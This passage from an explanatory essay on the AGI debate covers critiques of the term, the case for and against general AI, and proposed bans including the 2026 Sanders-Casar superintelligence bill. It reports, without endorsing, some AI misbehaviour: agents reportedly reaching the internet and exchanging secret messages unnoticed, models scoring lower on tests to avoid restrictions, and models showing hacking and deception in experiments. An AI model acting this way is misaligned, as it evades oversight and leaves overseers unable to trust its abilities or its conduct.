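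That substitute is at least as vague and disputed as AGI. The paper also offers examples, but no measurements, to support its claim that AGI makes the six problems worse. Benchmark chasing, for example, was common in narrow AI long before most researchers would use the term AGI. The argument is stronger against using "AGI" to measure progress than against trying to build general systems, since a team can aim for generality and still define every test exactly. ARC Prize tries to do this, although Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suspect that its benchmark just gives people another record to beat.

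### Who benefits from the term

Hanna and Bender (2025) argue in *The Myth of AGI* that the vagueness of the term "AGI" benefits the people who promote it, because it lets executives promise endless abundance, raise billions and avoid accountability for what their products do now. In most of their examples, a promise about future AI takes the place of a policy. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said that people should not worry about the emissions of AI systems because AGI would solve climate change. California's governor suggested that AI could help with homelessness. Hanna and Bender also blame such promises for the House of Representatives' 2025 vote for a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, which the Senate later removed.

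Their political point does not depend on how good the technology is. Homelessness persists partly because voters and officials disagree about where to build houses and who should pay, and better AI would not settle that disagreement. Their technical point is weaker. They describe chatbots as proficient only at predicting words, but training on word prediction has since produced systems that prove major theorems. A term can also benefit its promoters and still describe something real.

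### The case for the goal

In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI argues for developing AGI because of its potential benefits. It hopes that AGI will increase abundance, speed up the economy and help people discover "new scientific knowledge that changes the limits of possibility". AGI could also give everyone help with almost any cognitive task, which OpenAI calls "a great force multiplier for human ingenuity and creativity". The company acknowledges serious risks of misuse, accidents and disruption, but considers the benefits too great to give up.

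The hope about science has held up best, at least in mathematics. The hope that everyone will benefit is harder to assess, because it depends on who owns the systems and what they charge. The 82 per cent in the AAAI survey who wanted public ownership apparently did not expect private companies to ensure on their own that everyone benefits.

Other supporters, such as McCarthy and Nilsson, cared more about the field's original scientific ambition. The history of LLMs partly supports their view, because OpenAI's aim of building AGI probably helped it go beyond narrow tasks such as translation.

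The best-known technical argument comes from "The Bitter Lesson", a short 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton looked back over 70 years of AI and concluded that general methods that can use ever more computing power, such as search and learning, eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge of a subject. In chess, Deep Blue searched through enormous numbers of moves and beat the approach of researchers who had tried to give programs a human understanding of the game. The same happened later in Go, and also in speech recognition and computer vision. The lesson is bitter because built-in knowledge helps at first and satisfies the researcher, but then holds the system back.

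Sutton's essay argues for general methods, which can produce narrow systems, so it does not by itself support AGI, although people often cite it in favour. Deep Blue used search, which works on many problems, but it could only play chess. A team could follow Sutton's advice fully by training one large network only on millions of mammograms. The case for AGI also depends on the assumption that a single system trained on everything will outperform many systems trained separately, which has been largely true for language but not for medical images. Even if general systems always performed better, people could reasonably decide that they did not want the most capable system anyone could build.

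### Tools instead of AGI

Anthony Aguirre is a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. In his 2025 essay Keep The Future Human, he ties the worst dangers to AI that is highly capable, highly autonomous and very general all at once. Systems that lack one of these properties are easier to control. AlphaFold, for example, is highly capable but not general, and a self-driving car is autonomous but can only drive.

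Aguirre wants governments to limit the computing power that developers can use to train and run AI, and to verify compliance through security features in the chips. He expects companies to respond by making smaller systems better and more specialised. He does not object to general-purpose models that people can understand and control. According to Keep The Future Human, such "Tool AI" can yield "(almost) everything humanity wants, without AGI".

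The exception implied by "almost" may be large. In the growth models, the very large gains appear when AI replaces workers, including scientists, so a world that allowed only tools would probably give up the fastest growth along with the dangers. Someone who thinks AGI has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe might gladly accept this, but someone who puts the chance at 0.1 per cent and has a relative with an incurable disease might not.

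A fixed limit on computing power would also weaken over time. If algorithms kept becoming about three times as efficient each year, after three years the permitted computing could do what would take 27 times as much today (3 × 3 × 3). Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit, or accept that it only delays developers. The limit would also apply to any large system, however narrow, including the recommender systems that choose which advertisements people see.

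### A ban on superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, signed it. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office (2026) quoted the statement in a draft bill to stop the construction of AI data centres.

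The statement would not restrict narrow tools. It does not specify who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus, and because opinions on the risk differ so widely, the prohibition could last a very long time. The statement does not directly contradict the AAAI survey, though, because a researcher could oppose a halt to AGI research and still want to stop before superintelligence.

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). It has not become law. The summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, lists these main provisions:

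- nobody may develop or deploy superintelligence;
- advanced AI development pauses until a new federal agency has set rules and a process for reviewing models;
- the agency monitors the most advanced systems, supervises the removal of dangerous abilities and oversees the destruction of any superintelligence;
- individuals who break the rules face up to 20 years in prison, and companies a "corporate death penalty";
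- the United States seeks international agreements and uses export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere.

The sponsors' case rests largely on recent incidents. Sanders's office said in a press release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, that more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI had found a way onto the internet and exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages, and that the company took nearly two weeks to notice. The office also pointed out that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to stop or pause if their systems outgrew their safeguards. The office was advocating for a ban and picked out the most alarming messages. Still, an incident that goes unnoticed for nearly two weeks is a reasonable argument for outside supervision. It is a weaker argument for a permanent ban, since better monitoring might also have caught it.

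### Can the law separate narrow from general AI?

The Act defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. This is a much lower bar than the word usually implies, and is close to the strict sense of AGI. In the press release three weeks earlier, Sanders's office had described the target as systems that "surpass human intelligence".

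This definition depends heavily on whose performance counts. Today's best models probably match an average adult on a broad range of written tasks, but not a specialist in each, so benchmarks could support either side in a prosecution. The libertarian magazine Reason makes this objection most bluntly in *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), which argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits they want to ban. The sponsors could answer that this is why they want to act now, and that the agency could remove dangerous abilities from existing models instead of destroying them. But developers would still need to know in advance what was legal.

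Without the words about easy modification, a company could escape the ban by selling a general model as a customer service program. But those words could also extend the ban to a harmless medical assistant, if its developer had built it from a general-purpose model and a user could easily adapt it to other work. The ban would not cover a chess engine or AlphaFold.

The Act has a second definition, which covers AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. This definition comes closer to what people fear, but nobody can test for that ability directly. Inspectors would have to infer it from lesser abilities such as hacking and deception, which some ordinary models already show in experiments.

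Lawmakers could draw the line in several ways:

| Basis for the line | Advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Ability across many domains | Targets generality itself | Developers learn a model's abilities only after training it, and some models do worse on tests when a high score would bring restrictions |
| Computing power used in training | Developers know it beforehand | Better algorithms weaken it, and it also catches large narrow systems |
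| Intended use | Fits existing rules for medicine or credit | One model can have thousands of uses |
| High capability, autonomy and generality together | Leaves most tools legal | All three are matters of degree |

The European Union has already put such a line into law. Its AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that displays significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk, and so needs extra safeguards, if training it took more than 10^25 operations. Combining a loose description with a number makes the line workable, though the number will need revising. However, a European developer who crosses the line has to assess and report risks, while an American developer who did so under the Sanders and Casar bill could go to prison. Courts can tolerate less vagueness in a law that carries prison terms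 than in one that requires risk assessments and reports.

Another option is to examine advanced systems before deciding what to forbid. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill by U.S. Senator Josh Hawley, would have the Secretary of Energy set up a programme to evaluate advanced AI. The evaluators would still need to decide which systems to test, but a mistake would delay a developer rather than put it out of business.

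Casar has since called a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason. Such a ban would not need a definition of general intelligence. But AI already writes much of the code at the leading laboratories, so Congress would have to decide how much of the research humans must still do.
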